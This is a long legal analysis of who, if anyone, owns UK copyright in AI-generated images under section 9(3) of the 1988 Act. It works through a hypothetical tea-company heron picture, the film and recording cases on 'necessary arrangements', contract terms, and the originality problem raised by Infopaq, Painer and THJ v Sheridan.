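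None of these grounds required the court to decide who had created the composite frames. The Court of Appeal neither endorsed nor corrected what Kitchin J had said about section 9(3), so its decision is not authority for the view that the programmer is the arranger or that a player cannot be one.

The one English decision was made by a single High Court judge, Kitchin J. Other High Court judges would normally follow it unless they were convinced that it was wrong, but the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court need not. Even in the High Court, a judge is expected to follow only the legal reasoning on which the earlier result depended. Kitchin J's finding on section 9(3) was conditional and rested partly on an assumption about the facts. It also did not affect the result, since Nova would have lost whoever the author was. A later judge who disagreed would therefore have several good grounds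 for not following it.

The decision has some persuasive force, partly because it is the only one. It is clearest about the user, who does not become an author of an image by operating a machine that somebody else designed, even if the image would have been different without them. It is uncertain how far this applies to somebody who types a request into an image generator, because a request for a picture, unlike a shot at pool, has an artistic purpose.

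### Five present-day cases

The table sets out five ways in which the tea company might have come by its heron, with a declining human contribution.

| How the picture came about | What a human supplied | Probable category |
|---|---|---|
| A photographer takes it and an AI tool retouches it | The photograph | Computer-assisted |
| An illustrator makes a sketch and an AI system turns it into a painting | The composition and outlines | Computer-assisted, at least as far as the sketch shows through |
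| A designer spends an afternoon refining it with detailed prompts | Many instructions, corrections and rejections | Uncertain, perhaps computer-assisted |
| An employee types one line | An idea | Computer-generated |
| An agent makes it under a standing instruction to keep the company's packaging fresh | A general aim | Computer-generated |

The retouched photograph is the easiest case. Arnold LJ noted that even a simple portrait photograph can be its author's intellectual creation, and removing a pylon from the background does not undo the photographer's choices. Doubt would arise only if the tool replaced most of the original picture. A court might follow the South African approach to databases and treat the picture as a single work with a human author. It could still limit protection to the photographer's contribution, so that a rival who copied only the reeds and water the machine generated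 would not infringe.

The sketch makes it harder to avoid asking what the human contributed. *Copyright in AI generated outputs*, by the law firm Bristows, reports that the US Copyright Office accepts that copyright may protect a person's sketch as far as it is perceptible in the AI system's output. An English court would probably reach a similar position. If section 9(3) works as Parliament intended, the awkward result is that the illustrator, as a human author, might have rights only in the heron's outline and pose, whereas somebody who typed one line might, as arranger, have rights in the whole picture. Nobody has tested this.

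Lawyers disagree most about whether someone who spends an afternoon writing prompts is an author of the result. A&O Shearman thinks a person can be an author by contributing ideas that are detailed, well defined and original enough to supply the expressive choices in the work. A designer who specifies the angle of the heron's neck, the colour of the sky and the position of the reeds, and gets what she asked for, fits that description. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give the user enough control, because they are essentially instructions that convey ideas. Bristows raises the related question of whether the creativity in the prompts shows sufficiently in the resulting picture.

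Unlike the player in Kitchin J's remarks, the designer is trying to make a picture, but she has less control over the result. Turning the knob turned the cue by a corresponding amount, whereas the same words can produce a different heron every time. If artistic purpose and skill are enough, she has a good claim to be the author. If she must also have determined what the picture looks like, her claim depends largely on how closely the system followed her instructions. She would be wise to keep the prompts and the rejected versions, since Schutz JA's complaints about Payen's sparse evidence would apply equally if she could produce only the finished heron.

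The American courts have not settled this either. In 2018 Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his AI system as its sole author. An appeal court rejected the claim in March 2025. The IPKat's *US Court of Appeal confirms human authorship requirement, including for AI* (2025) stresses the court's remark that requiring a human author does not stop works made *with* AI from being protected. Cleary Gottlieb's *Thaler Perlmutter further confirms human authorship required for copyright* points out that the court did not say how much a human must do, because Thaler named no human. *AI, art and global approaches to copyright law*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. In the UK, *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI*, another Bristows article, lists the necessary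 degree of human input among the questions still open after the High Court's ruling.

The one-line heron is probably computer-generated, but only if nobody other than the employee is its author. The engineers are unlikely authors because, unlike Jones, they did not draw the picture's elements or decide where to place them. Their connection with the picture is more like that of the weather-chart programmer in the textbook. The artists whose work trained the model did draw herons, but an image model does not normally build a picture by layering stored drawings, as Pocket Money did. If the model reproduces a wildlife photographer's picture almost exactly, the photographer is the author, and the tea company has a copy of her work instead of a new one.

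The agent's picture is the clearest example of a computer-generated work, since no human asked for a heron or any other bird. According to Chambers and Partners' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), UK law does not define autonomous or agentic systems or treat them as a separate legal category, so the ordinary definition in section 178 applies. The company might argue that an employee made a real decision by picking this picture from fifty the agent had made, but a gallery customer makes the same sort of decision without becoming the painter.

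The answer could change if the company's designer had drawn the heron, the lake and the lettering, and the agent had merely combined them in different layouts according to her rules. She would then be in much the same position as Jones. On the better view of Nova, the pictures would have a human author, even though she had never seen them and was away when the agent made them.

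## Who makes the "necessary arrangements"

If the tea company's heron has no human author, a court must identify the person who undertook the arrangements necessary for its creation. Kitchin J did this in a few sentences in Nova, where the man he identified had drawn the pictures and written the program himself. Parliament borrowed the phrase from the law of films and sound recordings, where judges have applied it more often, and their decisions there are the best guide to its meaning.

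Cases about films and records are of limited help here. Making a film or a record involves hiring people, booking places and spending money, so a judge has many arrangements to examine, whereas an employee who types one line into an image service arranges almost nothing.

### The film and recording cases

*Century Communications v Mayfair Entertainment* (1993) concerned a film shot in China. A Chinese company controlled all the work there and engaged the director and the actors, while a Hong Kong company funded the film. Sir Mervyn Davies held that the Hong Kong company had undertaken the arrangements, because the film would not have existed if that company had not started the project, organised what it needed and paid for it. In his view, the Chinese company had only helped. He also looked beyond the shoot, so preparation and later work can count.

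Two years later the same judge decided *A&M Records v Video Collection* (1995), about music that the ice dancers Torvill and Dean would skate to and then sell to the public. The skaters told a man known in the reports as P what they wanted. P found another man, R, and agreed to pay him a fee that would leave R a profit. R then commissioned the orchestral scores, booked the studio, and hired and paid 51 musicians, a sound engineer and a fixer. Although R arranged everything in the ordinary sense, the judge held that P had made the necessary arrangements.

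*Beggars Banquet v Carlton Television* (1993) reached court only as an application for a temporary injunction, where a judge considers whether a claim is arguable rather than whether it is right. Warner J held that the arrangements for a film include providing the finance. But he thought it "eminently arguable" that the relevant person was whoever was directly responsible for paying the production costs, not a bank that had lent the money.

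The summaries of all three cases come from the Patents County Court's *Slater v Wimmer* (2012), which is also the fullest worked example of the test. Per Wimmer, a financier and adventurer, wanted a film of himself skydiving over Mount Everest in 2008. He took Stephen Slater, a 21-year-old cameraman, and paid his travel costs but no salary. Slater sued for infringement after a programme on Danish television included two minutes and thirteen seconds of his footage.

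Judge Birss considered five candidates for the producer of the footage. The expedition company, High & Wild, had organised the skydive but not the filming. A production company had supplied video equipment, and a filmmaker had recommended Slater, but neither had a contract to make the film. Slater had decided where to point the camera, which made him the principal director, but he was filming only because Wimmer had decided on the project and arranged for somebody to film it. Wimmer had also engaged a second cameraman, a still photographer and a cinematographer. Birss held that Wimmer was the producer, since he "was not merely the banker, the project was his project".

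These roles are harder to separate on a small recording. *Bamgboye v Reed & Others*, a case summary by the barristers' chambers 5RB, describes a 2002 dispute over a track called "Bouncing Flow". The claimant had worked with the defendants on several commercially released tracks and said he had helped compose this one. They denied that he had made any material contribution or had any rights in the recording. Somebody who wrote half the tune has a share in the music, but he has a share in the recording only if he also helped make the necessary arrangements for making it.

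### What the judges weigh

Birss called the question "highly fact sensitive", and no judge has drawn up a formal list of factors. Judges have repeatedly considered who started the project, who organised it, who paid for it or stood to lose money on it, and who was responsible for the bills.

Starting the project seems to matter most. It was Wimmer's main advantage over Slater, and the Hong Kong company's over the Chinese one. It means starting the disputed work itself, not something the work depends on. High & Wild's owner had thought of the Everest skydive before Wimmer rang him, but that did not make his company the producer of a film about it.

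India's copyright statute defines the producer of a film as whoever takes the initiative and responsibility for making it. The Madras High Court applied that definition to two men who each claimed to have produced a film called *Mani*. BananaIP's *Who Produced Money, and Who Owns the Copyright?* reports that the court found for Kishore Kumar and described the rival side's role as secondary. According to IP Adjutor (2026), the shooting ledger and the crew agreements were the most persuasive evidence. The rival could not produce the bound script he claimed to have, and his firm's documents were dated before the firm existed. The Indian wording differs from the British, but an English court would want much the same evidence.

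Organising counts for less than the word "arrangements" implies. The Chinese company and R had done nearly all of the organising, but they lost because they were doing it for somebody else's project.

Payment matters, but it is not enough on its own. Birss said that one cannot go too far up the chain, and that a bank is not the arranger even if it supplied all the money. A&O Shearman similarly reads the cases to mean that judges look for the "moving force" behind a work, which excludes both a remote financier and a person who merely presses the button.

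The closest recent examination of who was responsible for paying came in April 2026, in the High Court of Justice's *Noel Redding Estate Ltd v Sony Music Entertainment UK Limited* (2026). Companies holding the rights of the bassist and the drummer of the Jimi Hendrix Experience claimed a share of the copyright in about 40 recordings from 1966 to 1968. Because of the recordings' age, the judge had to apply the 1956 Act, under which the first owner was whoever owned the master tape, or whoever had commissioned the recording and agreed to pay for it.

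The band's two producers had undertaken to pay the recording costs. Their contract also let them deduct those costs from the band's earnings, so the claimants argued that the musicians had ultimately paid. Edwin Johnson J disagreed. He asked who had a contractual duty to pay the studios, and found that the producers did. The one surviving invoice, from November 1966, was addressed to them. Their right to deduct the costs depended on the band earning money, and it was irrelevant in any case because the question was who had made the arrangements at the time of each recording.

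This reasoning would be useful in a case about AI, since image services bill someone for their use. It does not fit perfectly with the cases on arrangements, however, because R, not P, booked the studio and paid the musicians for Torvill and Dean, and he still lost. A court applying section 9(3) would probably treat liability for the bills as good evidence of who was running the project, but give it less weight where a contractor had taken on the bills in return for a fee.

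### One heron, four parties

Suppose the tea company has no AI tools and orders its picture from a design company for a fixed price of £500. The design company uses an image model that a developer trained at great expense and rents out for a few pence a picture. The design company has built the model into its own software, with its own settings. One of its employees types a one-line prompt, looks at the result, and sends the picture of the heron to the tea company.

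| Party | Started the project? | Organised it? | Paid or bore the risk? | Answerable for its costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No, only the model | Kept the model running | Paid for training, risked nothing on this picture | Only for its own costs |
| Design company | Took the order and chose to use AI | Yes | Loses money if the job overruns or the client rejects it | Yes, to the developer |
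| Employee | Only for her employer | Typed the request and chose the result | No, her wages are the same either way | No |
| Tea company | Yes, it wanted a picture | Ordered and approved it | Paid the price | Only to the design company |

The developer did more than anybody to make the heron possible, but almost nothing to produce this particular one. It resembles High & Wild, whose expedition gave Slater something to film, and the studio in Lord Beaverbrook's example. In a case about Bruce Springsteen's early recordings, a studio had supplied the equipment and possibly the blank tape, but the court inferred that the tape belonged to the company that had made and paid for the arrangements with the studio. The judge in the Hendrix dispute followed that decision.

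The employee was the most directly involved in generating the image. She chose the words and picked out the heron, but she did both for her employer, with its software and at its expense. The judge in *Century* treated the Hong Kong company as the arranger even though its president was the film's producer in the industry's sense. On that approach the design company would be the arranger in its own right, and no court would have to decide whether the heron was "made by" an employee. A freelancer with her own subscription would probably be the arranger herself, because she would take the order, pay the developer and risk not being paid for the evening's work.

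That leaves the design company and its client, the tea company. The tea company can argue that the heron would not exist without its order, which is roughly what Sir Mervyn Davies said about the Hong Kong company's film. It can also compare itself to P, who hired R for a fee and left the details to him. But the tea company may have more in common with Torvill and Dean, who told P what they wanted. In that case the design company is like P, who took on the job of getting the work made.

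The Hendrix case also favours the design company. The claimants argued that the musicians had commissioned the recordings, because the producers had promised to procure studios for them. The judge replied that the musicians took no part in procuring the studios and merely had the benefit of a promise that someone else would do it. The tea company is in much the same position with the picture.

The law on ordinary commissions also suggests that ordering and paying for a picture does not make the customer its arranger. The 1956 Act gave copyright in a photograph or sound recording to a customer who ordered it and agreed to pay, but the 1988 Act has no such rule. If ordering and paying were enough, Parliament would have abolished the old rule for human photographers and kept it for computer-generated pictures, which it is unlikely to have intended.

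The design company is probably the arranger, but a small change in the facts could reverse the result. If the tea company had planned a series of 200 birds, chosen the model, asked to see the rejected pictures and repaid the developer's charges as they arose, it would look like the Hong Kong company, and the design company would only have helped.

### When an agent starts the work

Now suppose the tea company pays the design company a yearly fee to keep its packaging fresh, and the design company passes that instruction to an AI agent. In March the agent selects a bird for the spring boxes based on the sales figures. It has a second agent write a description, a third produce fifty pictures with the developer's model, and a fourth choose one and lay out the box. The chosen picture shows a heron, and no human sees it until the design reaches someone at the printer's.

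None of the agents can be the arranger, because section 9(3) requires a person, but there may still be an arranger. In the film and recording cases, many people who did the organising did not count as the arranger because they were doing it for somebody else. If R's work in organising 51 musicians and a studio booking could count as P's arrangements, then the agents' work in producing a description and fifty pictures can count as the design company's.

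Long chains of delegation are not new either. The Hendrix judgment discusses *James Arnold v Miafern* (1980), in which a scarf supplier ordered printed transfers from one firm, which ordered the rubber printing plates from another. The judge held "with a little hesitation" that the supplier had commissioned the plates. He said this could be true even of a customer who did not know that plates were necessary. Otherwise, he thought, a subcontractor far down the chain could hold everyone else to ransom. The case concerned the old rule on commissions, not arrangements, but the practical worry is the same, since the copyright in the heron should not depend on which of four agents called up the image model.

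The harder question is who started the work. The scarf supplier had ordered a particular design and P knew what the music was for, but the design company did not know there would be a bird. The company can reply that the statute does not require an arranger to foresee the result. A weather service that sets a computer to print a chart every hour has surely arranged for each chart, including those printed while everyone is asleep. But the weather service knows it will get charts, whereas a general instruction to keep the packaging fresh might produce a heron, a slogan or a new shape of box.

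A court would probably accept the standing instruction as enough while the agent keeps to its task, but is less likely to do so if the agent strays. Suppose the packaging agent, unprompted, composes a jingle and posts it online. The design company has not started anything that could sensibly be called a musical project. Its best remaining arguments are that it set the agent going, could have stopped it, and paid for the computing. Payment will usually be the easiest to prove, because the developer's records will show whose account was charged, but by itself it shows only that the company financed the work.

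If the design company's agent orders the picture from another firm's agent, which then makes it, that firm seems to be in R's position and the design company keeps its claim. If the other firm's agent had made the heron a week earlier and put it in a library of pictures for sale, that firm had already undertaken the necessary arrangements. The design company would then have bought only a licence, or the copyright if the terms transferred it. Two agents could complete either transaction in under a second, and someone would later have to work out from the logs which one had taken place.

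### Rival readings

Recent British commentators most often favour the person who writes the prompt. The law firm RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* (2026) states that with generative AI the author "will usually be the person who inputs the prompt(s)", which is also the government's view. This reading suits someone working alone, who has the idea, pays for the subscription and decides what to keep.

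Treating the user as the person who makes the arrangements fits the film cases less well if "the person who inputs the prompt" means whoever is at the keyboard. Slater held the camera, but he did not make the arrangements for the film. A&O Shearman warns that the user of an AI system may struggle to claim authorship by giving the final instruction, and will have to do more. The reading is more persuasive if the user is the person or business on whose behalf somebody types, which is how the design company qualifies. It is little help where nobody enters a prompt.

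Other commentators think the person who makes the necessary arrangements will normally be the programmer or engineer who created the algorithm. A&O Shearman reports this view without endorsing it. Its supporters can cite Nova, in which Kitchin J held that the game's designer, rather than its player, had made the arrangements.

The argument for treating the developer as the author is strong for systems that do one narrow thing. A&O Shearman's examples include *No Man's Sky*, a video game that generates new landscapes as the player explores. The argument is weak for a general image model, whose developer does not know what its customers will ask for. It would also have the odd commercial effect of making each of a handful of developers the legal author of pictures that millions of other people had asked for. Developers have invested a great deal, and the 1987 ministers wanted to protect that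 investment, but developers already have revenue from renting out the model and copyright in its code.

Section 9(3) may allow two parties to be arrangers together, although A&O Shearman thinks it allows only a single author. A singular word in a British statute includes the plural unless the context shows otherwise, and in 1977, before the present rule existed, the Whitford Committee was willing to treat the people behind a computer's output as joint authors. Two design companies that shared a budget and ran the agents together would be natural joint arrangers. A developer and its customer would not be, because joint authorship requires collaboration, and a developer that rents out a model to all comers does not collaborate on each picture.

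In *Slater*, Slater and Wimmer became co-owners in equal shares, one as principal director and the other as producer, so the case does not support joint arrangers, although it sometimes appears to. Section 9(3) has no equivalent of the director, because anyone with that degree of creative control over a picture would be its human author.

The outcome in *Slater* also shows a drawback of joint ownership. A co-owner needs the other's consent to copy the work, so Wimmer infringed by using the footage in Denmark and Slater infringed by putting his own film on YouTube. If a developer shared the copyright in every picture its system generated, its customers would need its permission to print their own tea boxes.

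Some works may also have no arranger. The lawyer Lorna Brazell raised this possibility in SCL's *Can Copyright Survive Artificial Intelligence?* (2018). She observed that section 9(3) assumes some person has always made the arrangements, which was valid in 1988 but might now be reaching its limit. Her main example was AlphaGo, a program that taught itself to play Go in three days. Somebody still has to start and pay for a system that trains itself, so the example does not quite show that a work can lack an arranger. A chain of AI agents that takes on work nobody asked for is better evidence.

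If there is no arranger, there is no author, and anybody may copy the work. Film law gives little support to a defendant who argues that a work has no arranger. Birss considered whether Slater's footage might have no producer and thought that would be wrong. But one candidate had planned the filming and hired the crew, so the case was not a hard test of the argument.

For general-purpose systems, the most convincing reading is that the arranger is whoever set the system to work on a task for their own purposes and at their own expense. This reading follows the film cases. The arranger will often be the prompter or the prompter's employer. In the agent example it is the design company, whether or not anyone typed a request for a heron.

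### What a contract can settle

Commercial parties can agree in advance who will own the output, so they rarely need a judge to choose among these readings. The 1988 Act lets people transfer the copyright in a work before the work exists, and the buyer then owns that copyright from the moment the work is made.

Providers of AI services generally use this freedom to give users whatever rights they have in the output. OpenAI's terms for individual users in 2024, for example, stated that as between the company and the user, the user owned the output. They also transferred to the user OpenAI's rights in it, "if any". With those two words, OpenAI avoided claiming that it was the arranger or that any copyright existed. Terms of this kind largely remove the developer from the argument in the heron example, leaving the design company and the tea company to settle ownership between themselves.

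If the customer and the contractor have agreed nothing, the ordinary law on commissioned work applies, and the customer usually gets no more than an implied licence. Following an earlier case about the radio station Classic FM, the Patents County Court said that a court may need to imply a transfer instead if the customer must be able to stop the contractor and everyone else from using the work, for instance because it ordered the work to sell copies free from competition. The tea company could argue that its packaging meets this test, because the heron would be little use as branding if a rival could use it too.

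The tea company would have a better argument than Wimmer, because it has at least paid £500. Wimmer had always insisted on owning everything and had told several other people so, but the judge found that he probably never told Slater. Since Slater was working without a fee, it was not necessary to give Wimmer even a licence.

A court will enforce clear contract terms even if they are harsh. The Jimi Hendrix Experience's contract gave the producers worldwide copyright in the band's recordings and paid the musicians a very small percentage. At an earlier hearing, another judge had remarked that this might be called daylight robbery "even in 1966". The High Court replied that it had to apply what the parties had signed because nobody had asked it to set the contract aside.

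A contract clause stating that the tea company "shall be deemed to have made the necessary arrangements" may stop the design company from denying it later, but it does not change who made them. The Federal Court of Australia took a similar view of a related role in February 2026, in *McCallum v Projector Films Pty Ltd*, where two people disputed which of them was the principal director of a documentary. The law firm Mallesons reports in its commentary, *McCallum v Projector Films*, that the court looked at the work each had done. Their contracts could help answer the question but did not settle it.

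The contract does not bind third parties, such as the rival that copies the tea company's heron. But copyright is property, so if the design company was the arranger and has transferred its copyright, the tea company can sue the rival as the new owner. A careful client can therefore ask everyone in the chain to transfer any copyright they hold, so that it owns the copyright whichever of them was the arranger.

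The rival can still dispute the tea company's ownership by arguing that the true arranger signed nothing, or that there was no arranger, so the transfers passed nothing on. It could also say that it had never seen the tea company's boxes and got its own heron from the same image service. OpenAI's 2024 terms warned users that others might receive similar output, and the transfer of rights did not cover what those others received. If the rival is telling the truth, it has copied nothing, and the tea company has no claim against it, however good its contracts are.

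## The originality problem

The rival that copied the tea company's heron has a more basic defence than any of these. It can accept that the company now holds whatever rights the arranger had, and reply that the arranger had none. Copyright protects a picture only if it is original, and the rival can argue that a picture without a human author never is. The argument has four premises:

1. Section 9(3) covers only authorial works, meaning literary, dramatic, musical and artistic ones.
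2. Copyright protects an authorial work only if it is original.
3. A work can be original only through what a human author put into it.
4. Section 9(3) covers only works that have no human author.

If all four premises are true, no work covered by section 9(3) can have copyright. Premises 1, 2 and 4 come from the 1988 Act. Premise 3 comes from judges, because Parliament did not define "original" for pictures, music or most kinds of text. A defender of the rule has to show that premise 3 is false for computer-generated works, or that premise 2 has an exception that the Act does not state.

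### From skill and labour to intellectual creation

For most of the twentieth century, English judges set a low standard for originality. In *University of London Press v University Tutorial Press* (1916), a dispute over examination papers, Peterson J said that an original work need not be new, but it had to originate from the author and not be copied. Later judges also looked for skill, labour and judgement, but as Dorsey & Whitney's *What Makes an AI Generated Work “Original”?* (2025) explains, a small amount was enough.

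The stricter modern test comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and began with a case about Infopaq, a Danish company that sold summaries of newspaper articles. Its staff scanned the newspapers, and software searched the text for each customer's keywords and printed each match with the five words on either side. The newspaper publishers' association objected that Infopaq needed permission, and the Danish Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether printing 11 words could count as copying part of an article.

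In *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009), the CJEU had to decide what copyright protects in an article, which the relevant EU directive did not explain. Three other directives protected computer programs, databases and photographs only if they were the "author's own intellectual creation", and the court applied the same condition to works in general. It reasoned that nobody can own a single word, but a writer can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining words. An extract of eleven words might therefore be protected if it expressed the journalist's own intellectual creation.

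Two years later the court explained what an author has to contribute. Eva-Maria Painer, a freelance photographer, had taken portraits of children in nurseries, including Natascha K., who was abducted in 1998 at the age of ten. When Natascha escaped in 2006, the newspapers had no recent picture of her, so they published Painer's old portraits without crediting her. Some also published a portrait that a computer had produced from the old photographs to show how she might look by then.

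In *Painer v Standard* (2011), the CJEU held that copyright can protect a portrait photograph if it reflects the photographer's personality and expresses free and creative choices. Painer, the photographer, had designed the background and chosen the pose and facial expression. The court said that a photographer can stamp a picture with a "personal touch" by making such choices. Wolters Kluwer's *Another piece of the puzzle, or is it?* discusses whether this phrase set a new standard or was only a synonym for the old one. English judges have since treated the personal touch as part of the intellectual creation test.

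It is hard to see how a machine could satisfy a test of personality, but neither case required the court to consider this. Infopaq's machine copied other people's writing, and nobody asked whether the computer-made portrait of Natascha K. had its own author. The closest thing to a ruling is a remark by Verica Trstenjak, the advocate general in Painer's case, whose opinion was not binding. Goold quotes her as saying that copyright protects "only human creations", although the human may use a technical aid such as a camera. The UK government submitted no observations in either case, although it had a computer-generated works rule to defend.

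The difference between the two tests matters most for the sort of material ministers had in mind in 1987. In *Football Dataco v Yahoo* (2012), the CJEU held that the great deal of skill and labour spent drawing up football fixture lists did not make them original unless it also involved free and creative choices. Statistical tables and weather data also leave little room for such choices, since the facts largely determine what goes into them.

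### The trading charts

The Court of Appeal made the change explicit in *THJ v Sheridan* (2023), the case about the charts that Mr Mitchell's trading software displayed. Mitchell's company complained that the charts had appeared in a YouTube presentation and an online class after Mr Sheridan's licence ended in January 2016.

The trial judge found the charts original because Mitchell had put enough skill and labour into them. Nobody had shown the judge the CJEU cases on the point. Arnold LJ held that the judge had used the wrong test, and reassessed the charts.

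Mitchell's side had to prove originality, and the best evidence was the charts themselves. Neither their artistic merit nor the quality of the calculations behind them mattered. Mitchell testified that the look and feel of the display was his "brainchild", and Sheridan's barrister did not challenge this or suggest that technical constraints had dictated the layout. The barrister did suggest that Mitchell had merely put together Lego bricks made by somebody else. Arnold LJ thought the comparison was a good one, but it helped Mitchell, because arranging ready-made parts can itself be creative. The charts were original, and Sheridan's side had admitted that it had infringed if they were, so Mitchell's company won.

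Arnold LJ found that the charts were Mitchell's own intellectual creation, so he did not need to interpret section 9(3) or say how a computer-generated work could be original, and did neither. *UK Court of Appeal rules on copyright in GUIs* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023) notes that the case did not concern a purely computer-generated work, but showed that a fairly modest human contribution can be enough.

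A High Court judge deciding about the heron would have to accept the intellectual creation test as the general rule, but could still say that *THJ* did not settle the matter, because nobody in that case had asked the court to apply the test to a work without a human author.

English courts may also have more freedom in interpreting originality than Arnold LJ had. He said that judges must read the requirement in line with the EU directive so far as possible. That duty reflected the priority of EU law over British statutes, and Parliament ended that priority at the close of 2023, six weeks after his judgment. In 2021 Goold thought it an open question whether the UK would return to the skill and labour test. Judges could not make that change for databases by themselves, because since 1998 the 1988 Act has stated that a database is original only if the selection or arrangement of its contents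 is the author's own intellectual creation.

### Goold's dilemma

Goold asks what sort of right section 9(3) creates, and tries three answers.

The most natural answer is that a computer-generated work is an ordinary authorial work with a special rule about who its author is. The provision covers only authorial works, and the 1986 white paper had assumed that even computer output needed human skill and labour. Goold also relies on *Nova*, in which he thinks the judge treated making the arrangements and contributing artistic skill as the same thing. That is doubtful, since Kitchin J mentioned artistic skill when explaining why the player was not an author, and dealt with the arrangements separately. Goold concludes that this reading, though the most plausible, is incoherent because it leads to the contradiction.

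Section 9(3) might instead have created a new entrepreneurial work, which would not have to be original. But the provision applies only to authorial works, and Parliament did not add computer-generated works to the list of entrepreneurial works in section 1. This reading would also give the owner a narrower right, usually without control over adaptations.

Goold's remaining candidate is a related right, a right that exists alongside copyright. Performers have one in recordings of their performances, and makers have one in databases that took substantial investment. A related right fits the statute no better. Section 9(3) appears among the provisions on the authorship and ownership of copyright. It treats the arranger as an author, and section 11 makes authors the first owners of copyright. Section 9(3) also has no requirement like the database maker's substantial investment.

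Goold finds that none of the three fits, and then poses a dilemma. If a computer-generated work must be original, some human must have supplied the originality. That person is the author and has ordinary copyright, which lasts longer and includes moral rights, so section 9(3) is redundant. If the work does not have to be original, section 9(3) has an effect, but it gives somebody control over material that would otherwise be free to use. Goold accepts that the law sometimes has good reason to protect unoriginal things. A performance expresses something of the performer's personality, and a database may be too expensive to build if anybody can copy it. He finds no comparable reason to protect computer-generated works, particularly now that AI makes them so cheaply.

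Only half of this dilemma would help the rival in court. If originality always needs a human, section 9(3) does nothing and the tea company loses. The other half, that the rule protects unoriginal works without good reason, is a policy objection, and a judge who agreed with it would still have to apply the statute. Goold makes a strong case for abolishing the rule, which he thinks the UK should consider, but he doesn't prove that the heron has no copyright.

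### Giving "original" another meaning

One way to resolve the contradiction is to give "original" a different meaning for computer-generated works. Goold rejects the suggestion that it might mean "new", because copyright has never required novelty, which is a requirement of patent law.

"Not copied" is a better candidate. It is close to what Peterson J said in 1916, and the 1988 Act already uses "original" in a similar sense for unregistered designs. The legal fiction in section 9(3) also supports this reading. If an original work is one that originates from its author, and Parliament has declared the arranger to be the author, then a picture that results from the arranger's arrangements, and not from copying someone else's picture, originates from its author. On this view, judges added premise 3 later, in cases where every work had a human author.

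Goold replies that the 1988 Act distinguishes being original from not being copied. It denies protection to a sound recording copied from an earlier one, but does not describe an uncopied recording as "original". He adds that lawyers long ago stopped treating the 1916 formula as sufficient, because it does not explain when a work can be said to originate from its author.

The test would also exclude very little. Suppose the AI service had returned a plain green circle for the lid of the tea tin. A designer who drew the same circle would have no copyright in it, because it is not creative. Under this test, oddly, the tea company would have copyright in the machine's circle, provided the machine had not copied it from somewhere.

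In its December 2024 consultation, the UK government suggested that the law might solve this by treating a computer-generated work as original if an identical work by a human would have been. The green circle would then fail and the heron would pass. The law firm Taylor Wessing finds this test particularly attractive as one a court might adopt without waiting for Parliament. It would be fairly easy to apply, since Arnold LJ decided that Mitchell had been creative from little more than the charts and some unchallenged evidence.

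A picture's appearance cannot show whether it is original. If one painter paints a heron from life and another makes a perfect copy of the painting, the two canvases look the same, but only the first is original. A court would have to imagine a human who had made the picture independently, with some freedom to choose what went into it. In practice the test would probably become whether the machine had copied an existing work and whether work of that kind leaves room for creative choices.

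It would also produce a strange result, given the rule's original purpose. A table of hourly rainfall would fail because it leaves a human almost no room for creativity, while the heron, which nobody had in mind in 1987, would pass. The more serious objection is that the 1988 Act has no provision requiring a judge to imagine a human author. The government presented the idea as a possible amendment, alongside removing the originality requirement altogether.

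Taylor Wessing says a court might also look for originality in the user's prompts or creative control. The firm points out that this conflicts with the condition that the work has no human author. If the prompts contain enough creativity to make the picture original, whoever wrote them is probably its author, and section 9(3) does not apply.

### An exception that Parliament did not write

The other solution accepts that originality requires a human, and treats section 9(3) as an exception to that requirement. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, sets out this view and its opposite. The opposite view is that section 9(3) only determines who the author is, so a work must still be original to have copyright, and a machine's output cannot be original.

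The best argument for the exception is that Parliament must have meant the rule to do something. Judges try not to interpret a provision so that it has no effect. The 1988 Act defines computer-generated works, names their author, sets how long their copyright lasts and excludes them from moral rights, all of which would be pointless if they could never have copyright. A court that found the wording ambiguous might also consider Lord Young's statement to the Lords about encouraging investment in artificial intelligence.

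Parliament's intention also led the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to think in March 2026 that a court was unlikely to hold that the rule could never apply. The government had already taken this view in its 2024 consultation. Fairhurst thinks the department seems to favour the exception, but the department has not said which reading a court would choose.

Blaszczyk (2023), in *Contradictions of Computer-Generated Works' Protection*, makes the most thorough case against any such rescue. He argues that removing the originality requirement would not be enough, because copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea. Without an author there is no expression, and so no "work" to protect. This is a powerful criticism of the theory behind the rule but a weaker reading of the statute, because section 9(3) itself refers to a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic *work*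 that is computer-generated, and Parliament was free to extend the word to things that copyright theory would leave out.

The rival view has better support in the text of section 1, which requires authorial works to be original and makes no exception for computer-generated ones. In 1987 the Lords rejected an amendment that would have deleted "original", but they were not discussing computers, so their decision is not much evidence about section 9(3).

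An exception would also leave the court without a threshold for protection. The court would presumably still refuse to protect an image of a heron that the machine had copied from a photograph, and it might want to exclude the green circle as well. It would then be applying the "not copied" test or the imaginary human author as conditions of the exception. That is easier to justify than claiming that "original" has two meanings in the same line of the statute.

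Whichever route the court took, the originality problem would return if the rival had copied only part of the picture. Under *Infopaq*, copying part of a work infringes only if that part expresses the author's own intellectual creation. If the rival took the bird's head and neck and drew its own lake, a judge would ask whether the head and neck show the artist's creativity. That test works for a human artist's painting, but no part of the machine's picture shows anyone's creativity. A court that made an exception to originality would have to make a matching one for infringement. Otherwise, the tea company could stop only copies of the whole picture.

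The exception is still the reading most likely to survive. It takes the words "no human author" literally and gives every provision on computer-generated works an effect, but it requires reading an unwritten qualification into section 1. The "not copied" reading has some support in the older cases, but *THJ* makes it difficult to defend as the general meaning of "original". The imaginary human author would be a sensible amendment, though it has no basis in the present wording. The tea company therefore probably has copyright in its heron, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on it.

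### Did the flaw exist in 1988?

The government says the contradiction arises from the modern originality test, which has evolved since Parliament passed the Act. Dorsey & Whitney also attributes the difficulty to changes in the law. It says courts applying the skill-and-labour test could find originality in works with no human author, and cites *Nova* as an example.

*Nova* is a poor example, because the arranger there had drawn the pictures himself, which took plenty of human skill and labour.

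Goold thinks the rule was incoherent from the day Parliament enacted it. He argues that skill, labour and judgement are human qualities too, and that anyone who put enough of them into a work would have been its author. Blaszczyk agrees that the old cases always looked for the author's own thought and judgement. The 1986 white paper had also treated skill and effort as human.

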